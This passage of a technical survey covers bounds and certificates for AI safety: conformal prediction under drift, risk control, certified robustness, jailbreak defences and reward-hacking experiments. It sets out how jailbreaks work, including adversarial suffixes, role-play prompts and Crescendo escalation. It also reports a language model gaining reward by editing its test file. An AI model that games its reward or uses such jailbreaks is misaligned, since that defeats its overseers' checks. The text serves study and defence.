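Part of the 9.5 points is slack in the bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a simpler bound for the case where all calibration data are random draws from one distribution. The gap is then at most the distance between that distribution and today's. A pool in which half the posts are old is at most 0.05 from today's posts, so the loss is at most 5 points. The 9.5-point figure is larger because its theorem also covers dependent data and arbitrary drift.

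This platform could also discard its old posts, since 500 recent ones are plenty for a 90% promise and the mismatch term would be zero. Weights become useful when recent data are scarce. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the method must return every category to guarantee a 90% success rate. A platform with five recent posts could add the 500 old ones at weight 0.1 and get a usable threshold, but under the bound its success rate could then fall as much as 17 points below 90%.

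For data that drift gradually, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor $\rho$ with each step into the past. If each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the distance from today's distribution, the success rate falls short of the promised rate by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 2 percentage points. If the distribution instead changed suddenly $k$ cases ago, the shortfall is at most $\rho^k$, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

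In each of these calculations, the developer knows $\alpha$ and the weights but assumes the distances, and therefore the mismatch term. Knowing only that recent data are more relevant is enough to choose sensible weights, but not to calculate the loss of coverage. The paper leaves open whether a developer could tell from the data that the gap is large. If new cases don't resemble the old ones at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

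### Very low failure rates

The mismatch term is added to $\alpha$ and does not shrink when $\alpha$ does. The table shows the miss rates that the bounds permit for the platform with 1,000 posts.

| Promised miss rate | Equal weights | Old posts at weight 0.1 | Equal weights, contamination model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 2.7% | 1.05% |
| 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0.21% |

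A mismatch of 1.7 points is tolerable when the promised miss rate is 10%, but when the promised rate is 0.2%, it makes the permitted rate almost ten times as high. For catastrophic harm, the tolerable rate might be one in a million. If the developer promised that rate and every calibration case were at a distance of only 0.001 from today, the bound would permit about 2,000 misses per million. The developer would have to justify a distance of about 0.0000005 to bring the mismatch term down to the promised rate, and would need at least 999,999 labelled calibration cases, because with fewer the method returns every possible answer.

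The last column of the table uses a different bound from the same paper, which multiplies $\alpha$ instead of adding to it. It assumes independent cases and a contamination model, in which each old case comes from today's distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from anywhere else with probability $\varepsilon$. If every calibration case fits this model, the miss rate is at most $\alpha/(1-\varepsilon)$. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for old posts and zero for recent ones, so its average is 0.05.

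This model suits calibration data that contain some irrelevant cases, but it fails when today's data contain something new. Suppose that 0.1% of today's posts use a kind of attack that never occurs in the calibration data. The total variation distance may be only 0.001, but the calibration data can't come from a mixture that includes today's distribution, so $\varepsilon$ must be 1 and the bound is void. If the prediction sets omit the correct category for every such attack, the actual miss rate is at least 0.1%, even if the platform promised one in a million. Developers concerned about catastrophic harm often worry about novel events, for which the additive bound may describe the danger fairly accurately.

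### What can replace the total variation distance

The total variation distance is hard to estimate, as Ben-David and colleagues noted, because it is a maximum over all possible events and a finite sample can't show which events differ in probability. Two samples of 1,000 posts from the same source would have almost no posts in common. The event "this post is in the first sample" would separate them almost perfectly, so a naive estimate would be close to 1 even though the true distance is zero. Estimation is also difficult because the coverage-gap bound uses distances between whole sequences, and a platform observes only one.

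The theorem also holds with the distance between the swapped lists of scores instead of posts. This distance is never larger and is often much smaller, because each case is reduced to a single number. Correia and Louizos still consider it impractical to estimate without knowing the underlying densities, so they use the Wasserstein distance $W$ from optimal transport. $W$ is the smallest average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For single numbers, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, and a developer can estimate it by sorting two samples.

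Suppose that calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that today's scores are all 0.01 higher. The Wasserstein distance $W$ between the two distributions is then 0.01, and a promised success rate of 90% falls to 89%. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the promised and actual success rates by $\sqrt{2LW}$ at any chosen error rate $\alpha$, where $L$ is the highest density of the calibration scores. Here $L=1$, so the bound is about 14 percentage points, although the actual loss is 1 point. For the bound to be 1 point, $W$ would have to be 0.00005.

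Correia and Louizos's main bound is $L\times W$, which is 1 point in this example, but it limits the average gap over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A gap of 10 points at a tenth of those values and zero elsewhere would also average 1 point. The developer cares about one value of $\alpha$, usually a small one. Correia and Louizos also derive bounds for a single $\alpha$ in an appendix, but consider them less effective as optimisation targets.

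Both bounds need scores for today's cases, and computing a score requires the correct answer. A developer with recent labelled cases could recalibrate on them, which would make a bound on the old threshold unnecessary. A bound that needs no recent labels would be more valuable, and Correia and Louizos derive one for classification. The classifier scores every category, so the correct category's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Using both extremes in the calculation gives a valid bound, though it may be loose. They also propose a narrower pair of limits, built from random labels and the classifier's own predictions. These limits usually enclosed the true scores in their tests but are not guaranteed to, so they are better suited to a diagnostic than to a bound.

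Xu and colleagues separate a change in the inputs from a change in the correct answers to the same inputs. The inputs change when people post more about an election, for example, while the correct answer changes when a harmless word becomes an insult. Developers can correct for changed inputs by reweighting the calibration data, which needs no new labels. For changed answers, Xu and colleagues use training data from several sources and assume that new data are an unknown mixture of them. A word that became an insult last week may not appear as one in any of those sources.

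Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, let the classifier label the new data and then calibrate on those labels. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ minus a measure of the classifier's error on the old data, minus a term for how far the inputs have moved. With $\alpha$ at 10%, an error term of 8% and a movement term of 5%, coverage would be at least 77%. The basic version returns at most one label per case, apart from ties, so its coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. The bound assumes that each label stays as common as before and that the developer knows in advance how far inputs can move. The second assumption may be reasonable for a camera with known physical limits, but a platform has no comparable limit on what its users write.

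### Coverage for groups, and coverage as a surrogate

Even with exchangeable data, coverage can be good on average but poor for some users. If 90% of posts are in the main language, coverage of 95% for those posts and 45% for the rest averages 90%. A developer can prevent this by calibrating each group separately, an approach called Mondrian conformal prediction. The data then need to be exchangeable only within each group, but every group needs enough labelled cases of its own.

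For safety, it can be more important to group cases by their correct answer. Hateful posts made up about 0.7% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled. At that rate, prediction sets could omit the correct label for every hateful post and still have 99% coverage overall. Calibrating on hateful posts alone would solve this, but a 99% promise would need at least 99 of them, and finding that many at random means labelling about 14,000 posts. Angelopoulos and colleagues also warn that shrinking the groups until every exact input has its own promise may lead to meaningless prediction sets.

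Coverage is itself a surrogate. If a post is a threat, the set {harmless, threat} counts as a success, but the platform still has to decide whether to publish the post, and the theorem doesn't apply to that decision. Like an error count, coverage doesn't measure how severe an error is, and it depends on the annotators' labels.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss rate with an expected loss, which the developer can define to reflect severity. The loss needs an upper limit $B$ and must never increase as the sets grow. For a filter that flags several kinds of harm in each post, the loss might be the share of harms it fails to flag. A setting $\lambda$ controls how cautious the filter is. The developer calculates the average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ on the $n$ calibration posts and adds one imaginary post with the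 worst possible loss. The chosen setting is the lowest one for which

$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha.$$

With 99 calibration posts, a maximum loss of 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, the average calibration loss must be at most about 0.091. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new post is then at most 0.1. Like the average cost limit in reinforcement learning, this guarantee allows rare severe losses as long as the average stays low.

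For data that are not exchangeable, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\alpha+(B-A)\,\Delta,$$

where $A$ is the smallest possible loss and $\Delta$ is the weighted sum of distances from the coverage-gap bound. The mismatch term now grows with the range of the loss. Suppose the platform counts a missed insult as 1 and a missed threat of violence as 100, and wants an average loss of at most 1. In the worked example with down-weighted old posts, the mismatch term is about 1.7, so the ceiling is 2.7. If the worst loss were 1,000,000, the same target would require at least 999,999 calibration posts, as many as a promised miss rate of one in a million. Including severity makes the surrogate more relevant, but it doesn't make rare disasters easier to certify. Farinhas and colleagues also acknowledge that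 the true value of the mismatch term is typically unknown.

The requirement that the loss never increases excludes some natural choices. As the filter becomes more cautious, a loss that counts both missed threats and wrongly flagged posts can fall and then rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) address such losses.

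### Conformal Selective Acting: a guarantee for one language model

The guarantees so far are averages over possible samples, but an organisation that deploys a system has only one stream of cases. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that runs its own medical language model. An automatic checker tests each answer against fixed rules on dosage, drug conflicts and citations. Under the hospital's contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail this check. The hospital updates the model every week, so older scores come from a model no longer in use and are not exchangeable with new ones.

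The hospital can withhold answers, and the method decides which ones to release. It samples several answers to each question and measures confidence by how much they agree. It then tests 15 confidence thresholds in parallel. Each threshold has a running total that starts at 1 and changes whenever an answer's confidence meets that threshold. At a typical stake, a pass multiplies the total by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of such answers fail, the average multiplier is $0.95\times1.025+0.05\times0.525=1$. If more fail, the average is lower.

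If a total doesn't grow on average, the chance that it *ever* reaches 600 is at most 1 in 600, by Ville's inequality. When a threshold's total reaches 600, the method certifies that threshold. At the stake above, this takes about 260 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 26 to the number of passes needed. The method releases answers under the most permissive certified threshold and withholds everything until it has certified one.

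The main theorem covers every moment of the deployment at once. With a probability of at least $1-2\delta$, the failure rate among the first $N$ released answers satisfies

$$R_N\;\le\;\alpha+\bar\nu+O\big(1/\sqrt N\big)$$

for all $N$. Here $\alpha$ is the 5% cap, $\delta$ is an error probability that the hospital chooses, and $\bar\nu$ is an allowance for drift. The last term is large at first. With $\delta=5\%$, the constants in the proof put it at about 19 points after 100 released answers, 6 points after 1,000 and 0.7 points after 100,000. An early cluster of failures is the paper's main reason for wanting a guarantee that holds at all times, but that is when this guarantee is weakest. In practice the method did better, and Khosravi and Huo recorded no breach of the cap itself in 480 replayed streams.

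The theorem replaces exchangeability with other assumptions. Developers may update the model only between rounds, not between an answer and its check. Lowering the confidence threshold must not reduce the failure rate. The method tries to ensure this by calibrating the confidence scores once on held-out data. A threshold that was safe must also stay safe until the next restart, although an update could make the model worse at the same level of confidence. A restart cancels all certificates, and obtaining new ones takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds.

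Finally, $\bar\nu$ must be at least as large as the actual drift. Khosravi and Huo recommend starting with zero and raising it if monitoring shows a problem. The mismatch term for drift is therefore an assumption, as in the coverage-gap bound.

The guarantee also covers only what the checker can detect. A rule on dosage will pass an answer that gives the right dose for the wrong diagnosis. The paper notes that harms outside the checker's scope need other safeguards, and leaves open how to handle a fallible checker, such as another language model. If the recorded failure rate were 5% and another 3% of released answers were harmful but passed the check, up to 8% of released answers could be harmful.

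## Proofs in certified robustness: what a certificate covers and what it leaves out

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every change up to a stated size to one particular input, whereas conformal prediction limits how often a system errs on average. The certificate assumes nothing about where inputs come from, but it does assume a limit on what an attacker can do.

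### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon after an attacker adds noise too faint to see. It also describes a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting". An attacker with a copy of the model finds such inputs by calculating how each small change would affect the output, altering the input in the most damaging direction, and repeating the process.

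Developers who train a model on adversarial examples can report only that the attacks they tried have failed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind. A certificate rules out a whole set of attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The developer has to define that set, called the threat model, in advance.

Most certificates cover a norm ball, which contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Distance is usually measured with the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The certified radius is the largest distance for which a method can prove that the model's answer stays the same. Finding the exact distance at which the answer first changes is computationally intractable for large networks, so practical methods usually certify a smaller one.

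### Randomized smoothing step by step

The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works for classifiers of any size because it only runs the classifier on noisy copies of the input and does not use its internal structure.

1. Add noise. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
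2. Count votes. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier.
3. Bound the vote shares. From the counts, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the true share of the winning label and an upper bound $p_B$ on the share of any other label.
4. Compute the certified radius:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

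The function $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the point below which a given share of the bell curve lies, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$.

The formula works because moving the image also moves its cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues identify the classifier that would lose the most votes among all those with the observed vote shares. With two labels, its boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. After a move of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the winning label's share of its votes is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, a move of 0.3 leaves the winning label at least 75% of the votes. The guarantee ends at a move of 0.64, which could leave it only half.

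No method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond this one. More noise increases the radius for a given vote share but also makes images harder to recognise. The table gives results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
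|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### What a radius of 0.64 allows

If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 255 steps of brightness, so 0.64 is about 163 steps. An attacker could apply that whole change to a single value, for instance to turn a dark red dot bright.

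A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is 388. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can change by 163/388, or 0.42 of a brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so the attacker could change at most about 26,700 of the values, or 18%, by one level each.

Many harmless-looking changes exceed the certified radius. Brightening the whole picture by one level moves it 1.52, more than twice the radius. A 20×20-pixel sticker that changes each value by 100 levels moves it 13.6. The classifier may well withstand both changes, but the certificate doesn't cover them. The noise used to produce the certificate is far larger, and typically moves a picture about 194. Random noise rarely points in a damaging direction, but an attacker can choose the most damaging one.

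### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input value, such as the original value plus or minus $\epsilon$, and calculates the range of possible results after each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the chosen label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the answer is certified. The method doesn't use sampling, so the certificate has no probability of error.

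The ranges in interval arithmetic tend to grow too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a network computes the same number between 0 and 1 twice, then subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Developers therefore have to train networks specially to keep the ranges narrow, and the time and memory required limit the size of network they can certify.

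### Three mismatch terms with three statuses

**Sampling error** is computed. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. If 90,000 copies vote for the winning label, its true share is at least 89.7% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.632. The same 90% vote from only 1,000 copies would give a radius of about 0.56. With 100,000 copies, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.625. Very low failure probabilities are much easier to achieve here than in conformal prediction, because developers can generate noisy copies without labels.

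The certificate applies to an ideal vote with unlimited copies, but a deployed program has to use a sample. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues propose using fewer copies for everyday answers and abstaining when the vote is close. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds and the program abstained 12% of the time. The certificate rules out a changed answer but not an abstention, so an attacker inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain far more often.

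**Looseness** in the certificate errs on the safe side, because the true radius can only be larger than the certified one. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the true radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, attacks succeeded on 17% of certified images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius, so the certificate understates the true radius of those images by at most these factors. A failed attack proves nothing about the true radius, and the attack used was not designed to be the strongest possible, so the looseness can be estimated only for images on which an attack succeeds.

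**Attacks outside the norm ball** are mostly unquantified. A change of norm is one exception, because a certificate in one norm implies a smaller one in another. An $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ covers every attack that changes each of $d$ values by at most $r/\sqrt d$, which gives the 0.42 brightness levels above. No similar conversion gives a useful bound for rotating an object or putting a sticker on it. Developers can certify a range of rotation angles separately, but they need a new proof for each kind of change. They have no estimate of how likely an attacker is to use a change that none of their proofs cover.

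### Whether a certificate implies security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, but the current answer may already be wrong. If an attacker alters an image so that the model misclassifies it, the altered image may still get a certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the certified radius around the altered image. Users therefore can't tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input.

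Cullen and colleagues also describe a useless classifier that ignores its input and gives the same category 75% of the time. With $\sigma=0.5$, every input would get a certified radius of 0.34. They add that certificates may help attackers, who can skip the region certified to contain no adversarial examples.

Mangal and colleagues had answered part of this criticism two years earlier. They measure verified robust accuracy, the share of labelled test cases for which the answer is both correct and certified. On a test set with 1,000 equally common categories, the useless classifier would score 0.1%. They prove that no attacker within the norm ball can push accuracy below the verified share. A certified answer stays the same when the input is altered within the ball, so if it was correct, it still is, provided the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. To ensure this, they assume that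 such small changes never alter the correct answer and that inputs with different correct answers are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. They report that standard image datasets satisfy this separation.

The smoothed ImageNet classifier has 37% verified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, so the theorem limits its error rate to 63% under any attack of that size. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images, so sampling error adds about 4 percentage points. Verified accuracy is also an average over test images, so distribution shift can make it misleading even though each certificate remains valid.

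In live use, nobody knows the correct label. Mangal and colleagues therefore prove another result, for a system that answers only when it can certify the input it has received. Suppose it receives an image with a certified radius of 0.64. If an attacker moved the image by no more than 0.64, the original is within that radius and would have received the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error.

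Smoothing is too slow for this check, so Mangal and colleagues prefer networks built with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. The developer calculates the constant once, and the system can then certify each input almost instantly from the gap between the network's two highest scores.

The disagreement is about how far the attacker can move the input. Two certified images with different answers must be at least the sum of their radii apart, because otherwise some image would lie within both radii and have two answers. With radii of 0.64, an attacker has to move an image by at least 1.28 to turn a certified correct answer into a certified wrong one. Changing every pixel value by one brightness level moves the image by 1.52, which exceeds that minimum. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker known to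 stay within the certified radius. But a deployed system can't enforce that limit, so the developer has to assume the attacker stays within it.

The useless classifier is therefore a good reason to reject a report that gives certified radii without accuracy, but it is no objection to verified robust accuracy. The warning about certified wrong answers still applies in deployment, because attackers can exceed the assumed limit and ordinary mistakes can also receive certificates. Mangal and colleagues don't address whether certificates help attackers. Knowing the radius may shorten an attacker's search, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee inside the radius, so the possible help to attackers is mainly a reason to restrict who can see the radius for each input.

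The two papers disagree less about the norm ball than their titles suggest. Mangal and colleagues defend it as a minimal requirement for security-critical systems. They argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", so proofs have to start from a calculable distance. Letting another model judge similarity wouldn't solve this, because an attacker might fool both models at once. This is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but Cullen and colleagues' criticism still holds, because the risk from other attacks remains unquantified.

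### Certificates for language models

For language models, certificates measure distance in changed characters or tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Most are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce content it has been trained to refuse. The separation Mangal and colleagues assume for images is harder to justify for text. Deleting four characters turns "I will not hurt you" into "I will hurt you", so a classifier robust to that change would misclassify one of the two sentences.

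SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers harmful requests to which an attacker has added a string of characters, called an adversarial suffix. It assumes that the suffix stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. From the length of the prompt and the number of random changes, a developer can then calculate the probability $\alpha$ that the jailbreak fails on a single copy. With $N$ copies, the probability that it fails on at least half of them is

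$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 80% and there are 10 copies, the defence works with probability 99.4%. But the developer assumes $k$ without verifying it, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice. As more characters change, the success rate of real attacks falls exponentially instead of dropping straight to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes, and sets $\varepsilon$ from measured attacks. In the example, if the attack still worked on 10% of the copies where it should have failed, $\alpha$ would fall to 72% and the defence would work with probability 96.6%, so it would fail more than five times as often. The mismatch term is now estimated instead of assumed, but the estimate only covers attacks that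 behave like the ones measured.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) also examines Erase-and-Check, a defence that doesn't need the suffix to be fragile. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit $d$, and runs a harm filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If an attacker has added at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the request without the added tokens. The defence therefore detects at least as many harmful requests under such an attack as the filter detects without one. Harmful requests that the filter misses remain part of the true risk.

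Both certificates require the attack to occupy a limited part of the prompt. Many jailbreaks are fluent requests for a role-play or a story, with the harmful intent carried by the meaning of the whole text. Deleting the ending doesn't recover a plainer request, and changing a few characters doesn't remove the meaning. Pratap and colleagues point out that against such prompts the certificate adds nothing to the model's existing protection.

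Other methods cover up to a fixed number of changes anywhere in the text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make copies of a prompt that keep its fixed instructions but randomly drop parts of the rest. The guarantee depends on how many copies contain something the attacker changed. Suppose a prompt has 100 removable tokens, each copy keeps 10, and the attacker has altered three. About 27% of copies then contain an altered token. If more than 77% of copies led to a refusal before the attack, most still will after it. With seven altered tokens, more than half of the copies contain at least one, so no certificate is possible even if every copy originally led to a refusal.

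Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the success rate of automated attacks on the language model Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept a usefulness score of 94.1% on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. They measured the 1.2% against particular attacks, so the true rate under the worst permitted attack could be higher.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives lower bounds on the probability that a smoothed model does *not* output the word "sure" for any prompt within a set distance of the original. It finds the worst case without trying every attack by treating the attacker's task as a knapsack problem, choosing the items that do the most damage for their weight, up to a weight limit. The word "sure" is a surrogate for compliance, so a harmful answer that begins differently would count as safe.

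Attackers may tamper with training data instead of prompts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers an attacker who can alter a limited number of training examples. In the standard approach, developers train many models on separate portions of the data and have them vote on each token, so one altered example can change only one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one token, 28 for another and 2 for a harmful one. An attacker must change at least 21 votes to displace the winning token, but at least 34 to make the harmful token win. The paper certifies both kinds of limit. Neither certificate covers jailbreaks, because a model trained on clean data can still respond badly to a hostile prompt.

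All of these prompt certificates cover a single message. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to bound the probability that a model stays safe throughout a conversation. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 95%, whatever came before, multiplication gives a lower bound of about 60% over 10 turns and 36% over 20. Liu and colleagues tighten this bound by grouping similar conversations into clusters and calculating separate probabilities for staying in a cluster and moving between clusters. They also use the probability that a conversation keeps most of its distance from unsafe states at each turn.

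For GPT-4o, the reported certified safety probability is 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it falls from 36% over five turns to 2% over twenty, which guarantees almost nothing. Measured safety was higher than the certified lower bound in every test.

These figures are better described as estimates than as certificates. The theorem requires the lowest safety probability over every conversation in a cluster and every permitted edit, but the experiments use 100 samples per cluster, which can easily miss the worst case. The clusters come from 500 safe conversations and may not include the situations an attacker would create. The experiments measure safety with a detector based on refusal phrases and unsafe keywords.

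The reported numbers also conflict with the formulas. The final formula multiplies the cluster-based bound by a factor of at most 1, so its result can't be higher than that bound. But for LLaMA-2 over five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the final formula and 0.34 for the cluster-based bound.

Even a correct version would cover only attackers who change up to five characters in each reference message. In the Crescendo attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one, using whatever messages are needed. Liu and colleagues state that their formal guarantee excludes such attacks. They suggest extending it by measuring changes in meaning with sentence embeddings, in which another model represents text as numbers. That would require a new proof for single messages, and an attacker might also be able to fool the embedding model, as Mangal and colleagues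 warned for images.

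## Experiments in which a proxy reward is compared with the true reward

A proxy reward is a training reward that only approximates the true goal. The proofs so far don't bound the harm from training on one, because each takes its measure of failure as given. Researchers can study that harm by building a setting in which they know the true reward. They train a system on the proxy alone, then score it on both rewards.

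These experiments can use very simple tasks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) adds hints to some multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the proxy rewards the hinted answer, while the true reward is for the correct one. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model solves number puzzles and gets the proxy reward whenever a test file reports success, which the model can guarantee by editing the file. Puzzles suit this purpose because a program can check the true outcome easily and exactly. In realistic tasks for advanced agents, finding the true outcome takes a lot of work and requires judgement.

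A proxy reward can quickly diverge from the true reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a language-model experiment in which the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps of ordinary training. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two.

### The correlated-proxy theorem

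Experiments that compare a proxy reward with the true reward can show that a proxy failed, but a mismatch term has to bound the size of the failure in advance. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a bound of this kind and test the training method that follows from it. They start from a base policy, which is existing behaviour such as normal human driving or the behaviour of a language model before reinforcement learning. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under this kind of behaviour. In normal driving, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes.

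A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes both proxies that never tracked the goal and mediocre policies that still beat the base policy.

Let $\tilde G$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $G$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The theorem is

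$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, under the base policy, of $(r-1)^2$, where $r$ is the new frequency of a situation-action pair divided by its old frequency. A behaviour that rises from 1 step in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 0.98 on its own. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does something that the base policy never does.

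The proof is short.

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.
2. Subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its variance under the base policy is $1-r^2$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain.
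4. The rest of the proxy gain is $r$ times the true gain, so dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

Suppose a policy has a gain of 0.5 on a proxy with $r=0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.6$. If $\chi^2=0.25$, the remainder accounts for at most $0.6\times\sqrt{0.25}=0.3$ of the proxy gain, and the true gain is at least $(0.5-0.3)/0.8=0.25$. If $\chi^2=1$, the remainder could account for 0.6, and the bound allows a true loss of 0.125. A developer who reported the proxy gain without $\chi^2$ would therefore leave readers unable to tell a guaranteed improvement from a possible loss.

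The theorem suggests a training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a larger penalty when the correlation is lower. Keeping the base policy gives a bound of zero, so a perfect optimiser could not get less true reward than the base policy. It might not get more either, because Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

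Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the distribution of *actions* instead, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In tasks with many steps, this penalty can stay low even when the policy does harm. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The bound for Constrained Policy Optimization contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ because small differences compound in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action differences alone fail to rule out a loss of true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

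### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In each, ordinary training on the proxy led to reward hacking.

- **Traffic.** Self-driving cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The trained car stops on the slip road for good, so motorway traffic flows freely and everyone behind it waits.
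- **Pandemic.** A policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated population. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose.** A policy gives insulin to simulated patients. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- **Language model.** A small reward model scores the replies, and a larger one stands in for the truth.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.

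The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The penalty column shows the best type and strength of penalty on changes in behaviour.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
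| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
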